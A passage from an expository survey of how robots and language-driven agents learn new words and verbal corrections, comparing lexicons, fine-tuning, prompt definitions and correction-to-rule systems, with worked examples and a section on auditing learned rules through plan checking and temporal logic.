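The agent translates "dump trucks have a dumper" into

∀x ∃y. dumpTruck(x) → dumper(y) ∧ have(x, y)

and its planner can use the rule immediately. A demonstration would leave more room for misunderstanding. Suppose the teacher replaces a yellow part of a dump truck with a red one. The rule could be that dump trucks have no yellow parts or that this particular part must be red, and it might apply to all trucks or only to dump trucks.

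Park and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on 30 series of 40 assembly tasks. The first couldn't learn the names of parts and made by far the most errors. The second learned names but no rules. The third also remembered individual corrections of the form "use this instead of that", which made no reliable difference. The fourth learned names and general rules and made the fewest errors. It was no better at recognising parts than the other two versions that knew names, so its advantage came from the planner's use of the rules. A rule against yellow parts applies to all 13 kinds of coloured part in the set, not just to one specific choice as a remembered correction does.

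This supports teaching in general statements, but only under favourable conditions. The simulator gave the agent the exact outline and position of every part and carried out its movements perfectly, and the teacher followed a fixed protocol. All four versions used the same symbolic planner, so Park and colleagues did not test whether a neural policy could learn the same rules.

### Changing the weights of a neural policy

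A VLA needs fewer lessons in ordinary vocabulary, because its web pretraining probably covered words like "teal". But pretraining can't cover usage specific to its user, such as a pet's name or what one family means by "the good scissors".

One way to teach it such a word is fine-tuning, or training the network further on new examples. For a robot, these would usually be demonstrations paired with instructions that contain the word. A new name for a familiar object should take far less than the hours of data π0 needed for a new task, but someone still has to provide examples and wait for the training to finish.

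Fine-tuning can also damage old skills, because different words share the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a very small policy computes a score w·x to determine how a robot holds an object, where x is a vector for the object's name and w contains the shared weights. The robot grips the handle if the score is positive and the body if it is negative. Let w be (0.4, 0.3). The user wants to teach the robot to hold a beaker by the body, and one training step subtracts 0.6 times the vector for "beaker" from w.

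| Word | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| beaker | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| mug | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| pan | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The policy has learned the right grip for a beaker but has also stopped holding mugs by the handle. The vectors for "mug" and "beaker" are similar, so a change for one affects the other. The vector for "pan" is at a right angle to the one for "beaker", so the score for "pan" stays the same.

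A large network follows the same principle approximately. A small training step of size η that reduces the loss L on a new example changes an old output f by about −η ∇f·∇L. This change is close to zero if f and L depend on the weights in unrelated ways. Overlap between them can cause forgetting, but it also allows the network to apply what it learns about one word to similar words. Forgetting is therefore not inevitable, and its extent depends on the network, the old skill and the new examples.

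Builders can limit damage to old skills in several ways. They can mix old examples with the new ones, so that training also penalises this damage. They can also freeze the original weights W and train a small addition, so that the network uses W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain only 65,536 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. Removing the addition restores the original network exactly, but while it is active it can still change how the network handles old words.

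A stricter method is to add a new row to the embedding table for "beaker" and train only that row. An instruction without the word then goes through the same computation as before, so the training can't degrade the policy's response to it. But the new row can only trigger behaviour that the frozen layers can already produce. It could give a known object a new name, but it probably couldn't teach the robot a new skill, such as tying a knot.

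Recent robot tests provide only indirect evidence about forgetting. Kwon and colleagues' fine-tuned π0.5 scored low on unfamiliar instructions, which shows that its new skills didn't transfer well, but not how much it had forgotten. To measure forgetting, researchers would need to test a model on the same set of old instructions before and after teaching it the new word.

### Learning a word from the prompt or a memory

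A user can also define a word in the prompt, for instance by writing "a beaker is the tall glass without a handle" before the command. The policy then computes π(a | o, d, ℓ), where d is the definition. Its weights stay frozen, and the user can use the word immediately. While the definition is in the prompt, it can also affect how the network interprets other words. Once it is removed, the policy behaves as it did before.

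This method, called in-context learning, works only if the network uses the definition. Duggan and colleagues' Hanoi test gives some reason for doubt, because π0 kept to its three-block routine even when it received correct commands for the four-block game. A network that follows a learned routine instead of a direct command may do the same when given a definition.

General models are better at interpreting unfamiliar instructions, but extra information doesn't always help them. Zhang and colleagues found that adding examples to GPT-6 Astra's prompt lowered its success rate, although these examples covered whole tasks rather than the meaning of a single word.

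Definitions also have to last beyond the current conversation. A system can store each one outside the network, along with a vector that represents it. When a command arrives, the system computes its vector, finds the stored definitions with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. This method, called retrieval, lets the system add new definitions without overwriting old ones, but it may miss the right definition or return one that doesn't apply.

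### A test of two parsers with crowdworkers

Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition*, compared a parser that uses a stored memory with a network that has to learn new commands by changing its weights. Crowdworkers typed commands to a simulated household robot with six basic actions, such as picking up and opening. If the robot didn't understand "wash the coffee mug", the user completed the job with simpler commands and then marked which actions counted as washing the mug.

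The memory-based system, which Karamcheti and colleagues call exemplar-based, removes the names of objects from each command. "Wash the coffee mug" becomes "wash the [object]", and its program also has blanks where the objects go. When a new command arrives, a neural network turns it into a vector and finds the closest stored commands. If one is close enough, the system copies its program and fills in the new object. Otherwise, the robot says it doesn't understand.

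One lesson about a mug can therefore also cover a tomato, much as LIA's lesson about Charlie covers Bob. The learned vectors can also match different wordings, such as "clean" and "wash", which a lexicon would treat as unrelated. After each task, the system retrained on everything the user had taught it, which took about 30 to 60 seconds on a computer without a graphics card.

The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence network, which takes a command and produces a program piece by piece. When Karamcheti and colleagues first gave such a network the command "wash the coffee mug", it returned a program to open the mug. They added a small grammar that handled basic commands so that users wouldn't get stuck.

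Twenty people used each system, and each person did five tasks of one type. Overall, the two systems performed similarly. Users of both ended up typing about one command for every basic action, so they gained little from what they had taught. The added grammar handled about 90% of the commands that the baseline understood, so the experiment provides little evidence about the network.

The exemplar-based system did much better on tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere. Each of these tasks took at least 12 basic actions, and by the fifth task, the system's users typed only about one command for every five actions. This result comes from only three users, so a larger study is needed to tell whether the advantage is reliable.

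Both systems output programs made of named actions, so the comparison also doesn't test an end-to-end policy. The baseline was a small network, whereas a current language model could almost certainly describe what washing a mug involves.

Karamcheti and colleagues think that people went back to basic commands partly because they couldn't tell what the system had learned. A system can also apply a new command too widely. After a lesson on washing a spoon, the exemplar-based system would respond to "wash the table" by trying to put the table in the sink.

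### How the methods compare

| | New lexicon entry | Fine-tuning | Definition in a prompt or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Often one to three, but about 13 for Rosie's shapes | Usually several demonstrations, or hours of data for a new task | One sentence, if the network can use it |
| Reuse | Within seconds | After training | With the next command |
| Combination with known words | Follows from the word's category | Possible, but not guaranteed | Possible, but not guaranteed |
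| Retention | Until someone changes the entry or a competing one outranks it | Later training can weaken it | As long as the system stores and finds the definition |
| Effect on old words | Usually limited to competing entries | Can affect any word that shares weights | Possible while the definition is in the prompt |

The lexicon's clearest advantage is in combining a new word with others. After LIA learns "forward", the category in its lexical entry guarantees that the word can combine with any contact's name. A neural policy may generalise in the same way, but the user can only find out by trying.

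Retention is harder to compare because these studies were short. LIA's users taught it in a single session, Karamcheti and colleagues' users did five tasks each, and Voxelurn's experiment lasted three days. None of these studies shows what happens to a household robot's vocabulary after a year of lessons from several people.

A lexicon can also cause side effects. If a user teaches LIA "forward this email to charlie", lexicon induction pairs the forwarding routine with both "forward" and "email". LIA then relies on retraining to give the bad entry a low score. Azaria and colleagues did not report whether old commands still worked after new lessons. Rosie's colour classifier divides the range of colours among the words it knows, so after learning "orange" it can classify some shades as orange that it used to classify as red. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate yes-or-no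 classifiers.

A more basic limit of the lexicon is that adding a word doesn't give the agent a new movement. LIA could learn "forward" because it could already create, edit and send emails, and Rosie could learn "store" because it could already pick up blocks and put them down. If a user asks a robot to whisk eggs and none of its actions can move a whisk properly, explaining the word won't help. Someone has to program the movement or teach it by demonstration, in which case a neural network usually learns it.

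## Correcting a mistake in words

An agent can notice a word it does not know and ask about it, but it usually cannot tell that it has made a mistake until someone objects. The objection helps only if the agent can work out which part of its behaviour was wrong, and the agent must keep the change to avoid needing the same correction again.

Appelgren and Lascarides built their block-stacking agent to study this problem. It has to stack all ten coloured blocks into one to three towers. It can measure each block's colour values but knows no colour words, and it doesn't know that the goal also includes colour rules. A simulated teacher watches and objects as soon as the agent makes a move that it would have to undo to finish correctly, for example with "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks".

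### Which rule did the move break?

That sentence has the ambiguity described earlier. It can mean that every red block needs a blue block beneath it (r₁) or that every blue block needs a red block on top (r₂):

r₁: ∀x. red(x) → ∃y. blue(y) ∧ on(x, y)

r₂: ∀y. blue(y) → ∃x. red(x) ∧ on(x, y)

The agent assumes that the teacher is truthful and is talking about its latest move. If a is the move, u is the sentence and G is the true goal, then

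Corr(a, u) ↔ (r₁ ∈ G ∧ V(r₁, a)) ∨ (r₂ ∈ G ∧ V(r₂, a))

where V(r, a) means that move a violated rule r. In words, the correction makes sense only if the move broke one of the two rules and that rule belongs to the goal.

A move can break a rule directly, by putting the wrong colours together, or indirectly, by using up a block that another one needs. If the agent puts a green block on the last free blue block, for instance, a red block may have nowhere to go. The teacher points at the tower after a direct violation and at the stranded block after an indirect one. Suppose the agent has just put block o₁ on block o₂:

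| The teacher points at | If the move broke r₁ | If the move broke r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| the tower | o₁ is red, o₂ is not blue | o₁ is not red, o₂ is blue |
| a stranded block o₃ | o₁ is not red, o₂ is blue, o₃ is red | o₁ is red, o₂ is not blue, o₃ is blue |

In both rows, the two readings differ on whether o₁ is red. An agent can therefore work out the rule from the colours, or the colours from the rule. At the first correction the agent knows neither, so it asks, "is the block I just placed red?" If the teacher pointed at the tower, the rule is r₁ if the answer is yes and r₂ if it is no.

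After a few lessons, the agent often doesn't need to ask. Suppose it gives o₁ a 0.8 probability of being red and o₂ a 0.3 probability of being blue, and the teacher points at the tower. The colours that would break r₁ have a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and those that would break r₂ have a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The agent initially gives every rule a 0.1 probability of being in the goal, so this factor cancels out. The probability that the move broke r₁ is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. The agent asks only if neither reading has a probability above 0.7, so it accepts r₁ here.

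The one-sentence correction changes the agent's beliefs about the goal and about two colour words. The probability that r₁ is in the goal rises from 0.1 to 0.91. (The extra 0.01 covers the possibility that the move broke r₂ but the goal contains both rules.) The probability that o₁ is red rises from 0.8 to 0.90, and the probability that o₂ is blue falls from 0.3 to 0.10.

### Learning what is not red

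Most lessons provide only positive examples. If a person says "put a red block on a blue block", the scene normally contains a red block and a blue block for the agent to learn from. A correction describes something the agent failed to do, so it also provides negative examples. After a direct violation of r₁, o₁ is a positive example of *red* and o₂ is a negative example of *blue*.

The agent doesn't make full use of the negative examples. It adds a block to its colour model for *red* only if the probability that the block is red exceeds 0.7. Its model of things that are not red stays fixed, though Appelgren and Lascarides say they could easily update it too. Without this extension, a user can't teach the agent to exclude maroon from *red* just by giving it maroon counterexamples.

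The negative examples do help the agent interpret other corrections while it builds the same tower. Suppose the teacher has objected to put(o₃, o₄) with the ambiguous sentence about red and blue blocks. Several moves later, the agent does put(o₇, o₈) and the teacher says "no, that is not red either". The word "either" requires an earlier object that wasn't red. If o₃ is that object, the earlier move must have broken r₂, which resolves the ambiguity. The agent can then conclude that o₃ and o₇ are not red and that o₄ and o₈ are blue, which gives it two more examples of *blue*.

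To make such revisions, the agent stores all the corrections from the current building problem in one network of probabilities. At the start of the next problem, it keeps its beliefs about rules and colours but discards the network. This limits the computation to a manageable amount, but the agent can no longer reinterpret individual corrections from the earlier problem.

### The rule in the planning problem

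Once a rule's probability passes 0.5, the agent adds it to the planner's goal. For r₁ the new condition is:

```
(forall (?x)
  (or (not (red ?x))
      (exists (?y) (and (blue ?y) (on ?x ?y)))))
```

PDDL expresses "if red, then" as "not red, or". The agent also declares *red* and *blue* as predicates and adds facts such as (red b1) to the initial state. The descriptions of put and unstack don't need to change. The agent undoes the bad move with unstack and plans again. The rule applies to all later towers, including arrangements that the teacher has never seen.

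Another kind of rule limits how many blocks of one colour a tower may contain. The planner has to count these blocks, so the agent also adds a counter for the colour and edits its actions to update it.

### How much the words helped

Appelgren and Lascarides tested the agent on 50 goals, with 50 building problems for each, and counted its mistakes. They compared it with two simpler agents. One carried nothing over from one problem to the next and only avoided repeating a move the teacher had rejected in the current problem. The other noticed the word "no" and where the teacher pointed, but ignored the rest of the sentence. It could still learn that blocks coloured like o₁ should not go on blocks coloured like o₂, and it sometimes tested a guess by deliberately trying to break a rule.

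| Rules in the goal | No learning | "No" and pointing | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on a colour and one red-on-blue type | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two of the red-on-blue type | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three of the red-on-blue type | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Over 50 problems with two rules of the red-on-blue type, the agent that used the whole sentence made an average of about one mistake every two problems, while the agent that used only "no" and pointing made two per problem.

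The agent can also learn from silence, because this teacher always objects to a bad move. Counting silence as approval reduced the average number of mistakes from 23.6 to 22.3 with two rules and from 38.3 to 35.5 with three, a small but statistically significant reduction. Phrases like "that is wrong for the same reason" helped most when the goal contained both r₁ and r₂ for the same colours, cutting mistakes from 17.7 to 11.8. The agent initially assigns each rule a low probability, so without such phrases it tends to explain everything with one of the two.

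Some implications required too much computation. If a tower has broken a limit of three red blocks, it must contain exactly four, including the one on top. Working out which others were red reduced mistakes from 11.7 to 7.7 in the hardest version of this test. But when the agent also tried to use the colours of all the blocks left on the table, it had to consider about a million combinations and ran out of memory.

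The results show that the content of a correction can be much more useful than the word "no". But the teacher was a program that used a few fixed sentence patterns, and a hand-written table linked each pattern to the rules it could mean. The agent only had to fill in colours and numbers. A person might object with "not there" or "you'll run out of blue ones", and the table has no entry for either.

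### Withdrawing a rule

The agent updates the probability of each rule as it gets new evidence, including the teacher's silence, and removes a rule from the goal if its probability falls below 0.5. Suppose the agent gives r₁ a probability of 0.91, and then puts a block that is almost certainly red on one that is almost certainly not blue. If the teacher says nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6. If the teacher also says nothing after a second such move, it falls below 0.2, and the agent removes the rule.

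However, the agent will rarely make a move that would show r₁ to be unnecessary, because the planner looks for plans that satisfy r₁ while it is in the goal. The teacher sees acceptable towers and has no reason to object. A mistaken rule that forbids something harmless can therefore stay in the goal for a long time. It does no damage until it rules out every arrangement of a particular set of blocks.

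A learned rule that conflicts with the teacher's real one is easier to discover because the teacher will object again, but it can also corrupt the agent's concepts of colours. In the example above, the agent accepted r₁ with a probability of 0.90. If the move had broken r₂ instead, o₁ would not be red, yet the agent would have stored its colour as an example of *red* and used it to interpret the next correction.

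A user would probably prefer to say "forget the rule about red blocks", but Appelgren and Lascarides do not include that kind of utterance. Deleting the condition from the PDDL file would not be enough to support it, because the agent rebuilds its goal from the probabilities, so a rule with a probability of 0.91 would return at the next update. The command would also have to lower that probability and find any colour examples that came from the mistaken rule, but the agent doesn't record which correction produced which example.

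Even so, the change would affect much less of the agent than retraining a network would. Each rule has its own probability, and removing one would not change the conditions of the others.

### When the teacher is wrong

Real teachers overlook mistakes and sometimes object only after the agent has made another move. Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, simulated such a teacher. They distinguished whether the teacher uttered a correction from whether the latest move deserved it. Their first agent had treated these as the same.

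Suppose the teacher in the earlier example misses 10% of the moves that deserve a correction and objects to 10% of those that don't. Before the teacher speaks, the agent puts the probability that its move broke a rule in the goal at 6.2%, because it starts with a low probability for every rule. After the objection, the probability of r₁ is only 0.37, compared with 0.91 for a perfect teacher. The agent therefore leaves the rule out of its goal until it has more evidence.

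Appelgren and Lascarides compared this cautious agent with the original, which trusted every correction. When the teacher overlooked some indirect violations but said nothing false, the two agents performed equally well. Both made more mistakes than with a perfect teacher, partly because the teacher didn't point some of them out, but by the end they were about as skilled as they would have been with a perfect teacher.

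Corrections at the wrong time did more harm. When the teacher both missed direct violations and objected to good moves, the trusting agent did much worse than the cautious one. In many cases the trusting agent never learned the task and acted almost at random. If two corrections contradicted each other, it could only ignore everything from that problem and move on to the next.

The experimenters gave the cautious agent the teacher's true error rates. A household robot would have to estimate those rates while also learning the rules. Neither study tested a human teacher.

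### Giving a correction to a neural policy

A neural policy has no goal file in which to store "red blocks should be on blue blocks". The simplest way to correct it is to add the correction to its prompt, but a policy trained only on task instructions may not respond appropriately to one.

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem in Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator instead of a vision-language model. The researchers added a constant error, chosen at random, to the policy's movements and then told it how to compensate, with phrases like "push right, slightly". Its success rate fell from 42% to 16%. The extra text changed its movements, but the change was the same when the researchers reversed the advice.

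Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* that two instructions with similar meanings can lead to very different behaviour, so rewording an instruction can have unexpected effects. Some skills are unavailable whatever the user says.

An earlier solution was to train the policy on corrections. RT-H and Yell At Your Robot, both from 2024, learned from phrases such as "move arm left". *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes Yell At Your Robot as having a high-level policy that produces an encoded phrase for a low-level policy, which moves the robot. RT-H also uses language as a layer between the task and the movement. A person can override that layer immediately by speaking, and further training on the corrections can change what the system does next time.

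These corrections can redirect a robot to a different object or step, as well as adjust its movement. They can also last, because training stores them in the weights. But Kwon and colleagues object that the robot needs new data, retraining and redeployment whenever its circumstances change. Training may also damage older skills.

### What a one-sentence push can fix

Kwon and colleagues asked how much a person could achieve without any training. The four types of failure they found in π0.5 also occurred in similar proportions in a second frozen policy, OpenVLA-OFT. Only one type, which they call execution misalignment, is purely an error of magnitude, in which the policy reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move. It accounted for less than a quarter of the failing instructions for either policy.

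Their method, CorrectVLA, addresses only this type. A person watches a video of a failure and writes one sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts it into four values:

(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0])

The correction specifies the direction of movement (z is vertical), its sign, its size and the time window. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step that the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. For example, if the model picks a size of 0.6 for a downward correction from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, the software adds a push that grows from zero to 0.6 of the largest step, then shrinks back to zero. The policy produces its own actions throughout, and the push changes only the commands that reach the arm.

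The same push can work in several episodes if the policy makes a similar mistake at a similar time in each. In "put the black bowl in the top drawer", π0.5 kept getting stuck at the drawer, and the correction "down, more" for the first half second rescued 9 of 10 failures. Reusing the same push worked worst for closing the top drawer, because the policy failed differently each time.

In simulation, one corrected retry fixed 65 of π0.5's 139 failures on familiar tasks. On the unfamiliar instructions of LIBERO-90, it fixed 33 of 328. The second rate is low mainly because most of those failures were of types a push can't fix. Only 64 of the 328 involved instructions that Kwon and colleagues had classified as execution misalignment.

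Some of these rescues may have happened by chance. π0.5 starts each action from random noise, so it can fail once and succeed the next time without any help. No test compared these rescues with simply trying again.

### Successes that the correction broke

The simulated retries also hide a cost, because they applied the push only after a failure. A robot that has learned from a correction would use it from the start, including in episodes that would have gone well without it. The effect on the success rate is

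Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

where p is the original failure rate, ρ is the chance that the correction rescues a failing episode and β is the chance that it ruins a successful one.

Kwon and colleagues measured both effects on one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Without the correction, 41 of 50 episodes succeeded and 9 failed. With the correction in every episode, 5 failures became successes but 8 successes became failures, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. A user who tried the correction only after failures would have thought it helped.

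The correction worked much better on a real arm after the researchers had moved its base. In this test they applied it in every trial, so the results include any trials that it caused to fail.

| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
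| Stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The missed grasps were alike within each run, which is the ideal case for this method. Folding and stacking had no single movement to adjust. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, taking 40 to 80 seconds per sentence. Other users might find it harder to judge the size and timing of an error.

Jeong and colleagues offer a way to limit the damage to successful episodes. They train a language model to reword instructions for a frozen VLA and a second model to predict whether the new wording will help. They then collect cases in which rewording did harm and check the second model's predictions for them. To keep the risk at 10%, they set a threshold that only 10% of these cases would pass. If the prediction falls below the threshold, the robot receives the original instruction. The limit holds only if later situations resemble the ones used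 to set the threshold. In settings like those it had trained in, the system improved the VLA's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm.

CorrectVLA doesn't learn from its corrections, which Kwon and colleagues describe as "replayed, never learned". The software repeats the same push, and a person has to give a new sentence for a new task or workspace. The other agent learned a rule and improved its colour models from the sentence about red and blue blocks, whereas "move down more" leaves π0.5 unchanged.

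The two methods also handle different corrections. Appelgren and Lascarides assume that basic movements already work and don't cover corrections to them, so their agent could not use "a little lower". CorrectVLA cannot express "the other bowl". In Kwon and colleagues' tests, more than 70% of the failing instructions involved a wrong target or plan, which a symbolic agent could in principle fix by changing its goal.

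### Changing the request halfway

A neural system can also fix a wrong target if something outside the policy interprets the correction. In RoboThink, a general model such as Claude Opus 5.5 monitors whether the robot is doing what the user asked and rewrites the policy's instruction if it isn't. If the user says "the milk, not the butter" after the robot has started, the model gives the policy a plain new command to pick up the milk.

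A new command alone often isn't enough to correct a policy. Training usually starts each task from its beginning, so a policy may not have learned to start one with the wrong object already in its gripper. When Zhang and colleagues changed the task after three chunks of movement, Fast-WAM completed the new task in only 7% of episodes.

Their solution is to have the robot retrace its movements before it follows the new instruction. It opens its gripper and performs its past commands in reverse order, each in the opposite direction, until it is back in a familiar position. This requires no training. They also tried it with Cosmos Policy, another policy based on a video model.

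| What the user changed | Fast-WAM | With undoing | Cosmos Policy | With undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 7% | 91% | 20% | 100% |
| The object | 71% | 100% | 47% | 100% |

The block-stacking agent also uses unstack to undo its mistake before it plans again. Both methods depend on actions that the robot can reverse. Reversing the arm's path won't put spilled milk back in the carton, and opening the gripper may drop something fragile. A planning domain can at least record that an action has no inverse, whereas RoboThink has only a list of past commands.

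RoboThink also deals with errors of movement. The general model estimates how far the arm is drifting and describes the adjustment in words. Fast-WAM couldn't follow such advice, so Zhang and colleagues trained the action-producing part of the network to read it. They paired the same situation with different advice and different target movements so that the network could do well only by using the words. Success rose from 42% to 84% under the random error, and from 9% to 87% under a fixed error in every direction. With no error, it fell from 96% to 89% because the general model sometimes reported a problem that didn't exist.

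This seems to conflict with a result from Kwon and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 mini to watch the failures and write corrections in the same form as a person's, but its corrections rescued none of the failures in up to ten attempts. They concluded that the person's sense of size and timing was the valuable part. However, RoboThink used mostly stronger models and gave them a table of commanded and actual movements. Even a model that couldn't see the images did well with the table.

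The errors also differed. RoboThink's artificial drift shows up directly as a difference between the command and the movement. If a policy instead aims three centimetres too high and the arm goes exactly where it was sent, the table shows nothing unusual, but a person watching the video can still see the missed grasp. RoboThink therefore doesn't show that a general model can replace the person in Kwon and colleagues' setting.

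All of these RoboThink results come from simulation. The robot also stood still for about eight seconds each time it consulted the general model. Its weights don't change during use, so if the same drift returns the next day, the general model has to diagnose it again.

### Corrections that outlast the episode

Several systems from 2026 are designed to turn a correction into something the robot can reuse. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits the list of features a robot considers when it plans a path, such as distance from the table. The robot scores a path by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results.

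Suppose a robot carrying coffee considers only the length of its path, with a weight of −1. A 4-metre path over a laptop scores −4, which beats a 5-metre detour at −5. The user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and FLEX uses a language model to make up to three kinds of edit:

1. ADD creates a missing feature, here closeness to the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
2. GENERALIZE widens it to cover other electronics.
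3. MASK removes features that no longer seem relevant.

If the new feature counts seconds spent near electronics and has a weight of −3, two seconds over the laptop lower the short path's score to −10. The robot now takes the detour, and it will also avoid a phone that the user never mentioned. The sentence doesn't supply the weight, though. FLEX learns each feature's weight from demonstrations, so the user still has to show the robot some good paths.

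An older method, ALGAE, can only add features. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best), it scored 1.00 in a test that required a new feature but 0.59 in one that required widening an existing feature. FLEX's extra operations address that weakness, but they also require more guessing. When a user complains about the laptop, MASK deletes the feature for the bowl, which the user may still care about. One correction could then cancel an earlier one without the user asking for that.

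OopsieRecover keeps the VLA frozen and stores each correction as a small program. The user takes control when something goes wrong, shows the robot a better movement and describes it, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model uses the recording and the description to propose a cost with a condition attached:

C = C_gate × (C_correction + λ C_task)

C_gate is 1 when the correction applies, such as when the mug is close to the plate, and 0 otherwise. C_correction measures the fault, here the tilt of the mug. C_task favours actions that still make progress, and λ sets its weight. When the robot works alone, the VLA generates several possible movements. The system predicts the result of each and picks the one with the lowest cost.

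The gate makes this more selective than Kwon and colleagues' push, which runs at a fixed time whether or not it is needed. Bahety and colleagues use the moments just before the user took over to decide when to intervene. If the lowest relevant tilts before three takeovers were 12, 9 and 15 degrees, the threshold would be 9 degrees. The system would then have reacted in all three cases, but it may also react to harmless tilts.

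With five to eight corrections per task, robots in the real-world tests completed 61.0% of the task on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Bahety and colleagues also report that the costs worked with objects, positions and scenes that the user hadn't corrected. However, the system can only select from movements that the VLA generates, so if all of them tip the mug, the drink will still spill. CorrectVLA is less limited because its push can move the arm in ways the policy would not have produced.

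MEMO, another 2026 system, turns local corrections into general skills for policies that combine neural and symbolic parts. Kwon and colleagues cite it as one attempt to solve the problem their own method leaves open.

FLEX and OopsieRecover both keep corrections in explicit features or conditions, much as the block-stacking agent keeps its rules. This could make a correction easier to withdraw. Deleting one of OopsieRecover's costs would restore the VLA's earlier behaviour in the situations that cost covered, because the VLA's weights never changed. If the robot had learned the correction by fine-tuning, its owner would need a saved copy of the old weights to undo it, and restoring that copy would also erase everything the robot had learned since.

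## Reading and checking a logical form

If an agent stores its lessons as logical forms, an auditor who never heard the lessons can start looking for mistaken rules by printing them all out. For Appelgren and Lascarides' agent, the printout would list each colour word with the examples behind it, and each building rule with its probability. The agent's PDDL file would not be enough, because it contains only the rules with a probability above 0.5. A rule at 0.48 has no effect yet but could enter the goal after the next correction.

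The printout shows what the agent has stored. To find out what the agent will do with it, the auditor has to check plans.

### A plan for frying an egg

Suppose a user has taught a kitchen robot the rule "never leave the burner on with nothing on it", and the robot now has to fry an egg. The example is invented, but the method of checking is standard. The robot's planning domain has five actions:

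| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | off | lit | off |
| switch-off | lit | off | lit |
| place-pan | bare | covered | bare |
| lift-pan | covered | bare | covered, egg |
| add-egg | covered | egg | nothing |

*Egg* means that there is an egg in a pan on the burner, so lifting the pan away deletes it. The burner starts off and bare, and the goal is *lit* and *egg*. The planner proposes light, place-pan, add-egg, and the auditor goes through the steps:

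| Step | Precondition | Does it hold? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | off, bare |
| light | off | yes | lit, bare |
| place-pan | bare | yes | lit, covered |
| add-egg | covered | yes | lit, covered, egg |

Every precondition holds and the last state satisfies the goal, so the plan is valid. A program called a plan validator can check this in a fraction of a second. But after the first step the burner is lit with nothing on it, which the user has forbidden. An ordinary goal describes only the last state, so it can't express a rule about the states along the way.

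Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. It adds four operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | True if |
|---|---|
| G x ("always") | x holds now and in every later state |
| F x ("eventually") | x holds now or in some later state |
| X x ("next") | x holds in the next state |
| x U y ("until") | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that |

The user's rule is G ¬(lit ∧ bare). The proposed plan violates this rule in its second state. If the robot places the pan first, the states are {off, bare}, {off, covered}, {lit, covered} and {lit, covered, egg}, and the plan satisfies the rule.

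This clears one plan. To clear every possible plan, the auditor can use model checking, in which a program explores all the states that the actions can reach. The burner is either lit or off, and it is bare, covered by an empty pan, or covered by a pan with an egg in it. That makes six states, and only {lit, bare} is forbidden. The robot can currently reach all six, including the forbidden one.

The auditor first adds *covered* to the preconditions of light. The model checker then returns a counterexample that the auditor may not have thought of: place-pan, light, lift-pan. The robot lights the burner correctly and then takes the pan away. So lift-pan also needs a new precondition, *off*. With both changes, the program finds five reachable states:

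| State | Actions that change it |
|---|---|
| off, bare | place-pan |
| off, covered | light, add-egg, lift-pan |
| lit, covered | switch-off, add-egg |
| off, covered, egg | light, lift-pan |
| lit, covered, egg | switch-off |

Each of these actions leads to another state in the table, and {lit, bare} is not one of them. This proves that no sequence of actions, however long, can break the rule in this model. The proof still holds if the user teaches the robot a new goal, or a new command built from these five actions. If the user teaches it a new basic movement, such as sliding a pan from one burner to another, the auditor has to run the check again.

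An alternative is to leave the actions unchanged and give the formula to the planner as part of the goal. LTL is defined over infinite sequences, but a plan is finite, a problem that Bauer and Haslum describe in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*. A common solution is to assume that the last state repeats forever. Another is to use LTLf, a version of the logic for finite sequences. The choice can change whether a plan satisfies a rule. For example, G(lit → X lit) means that a lit burner stays lit. The plan that starts with the pan satisfies this rule if the last state repeats, but violates it in LTLf, because the burner is lit in the last state and there is no next state. An auditor therefore has to know which interpretation the agent uses before reading any rule that contains X.

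### From an action back to a lesson

Suppose the auditor now sees the robot place the pan first and wants to know why. The preconditions explain why the pan has to come before the egg, since add-egg requires *covered* and place-pan makes it true. The pan comes before the flame because of the rule about bare burners.

The auditor can confirm this by deleting the rule and checking whether the planner now allows light to come first. Rerunning the planner after the deletion is a weaker test, since both orders take three steps and it might return the same one by chance. Deletion can mislead if two lessons require the same thing. If the user also once said "put the pan on before you light it", deleting either rule alone changes nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

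To trace a rule back to the lesson it came from, the agent needs a record of who said what, when, and which entries changed as a result. A precondition in a PDDL file doesn't include that record. Appelgren and Lascarides' agent discards its network of corrections after each building problem, so its rules can be traced back only to a probability. Lessons are easier to trace in LIA, the phone assistant, because it keeps each one as a training example. But an auditor who wants to know why LIA preferred one reading of a sentence to another has to examine a set of weights learned from many lessons.

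Keeping a log would fix most of this at little cost. It is much harder to make sure that the auditor understands the rules.

### Can people tell a good rule from a bad one?

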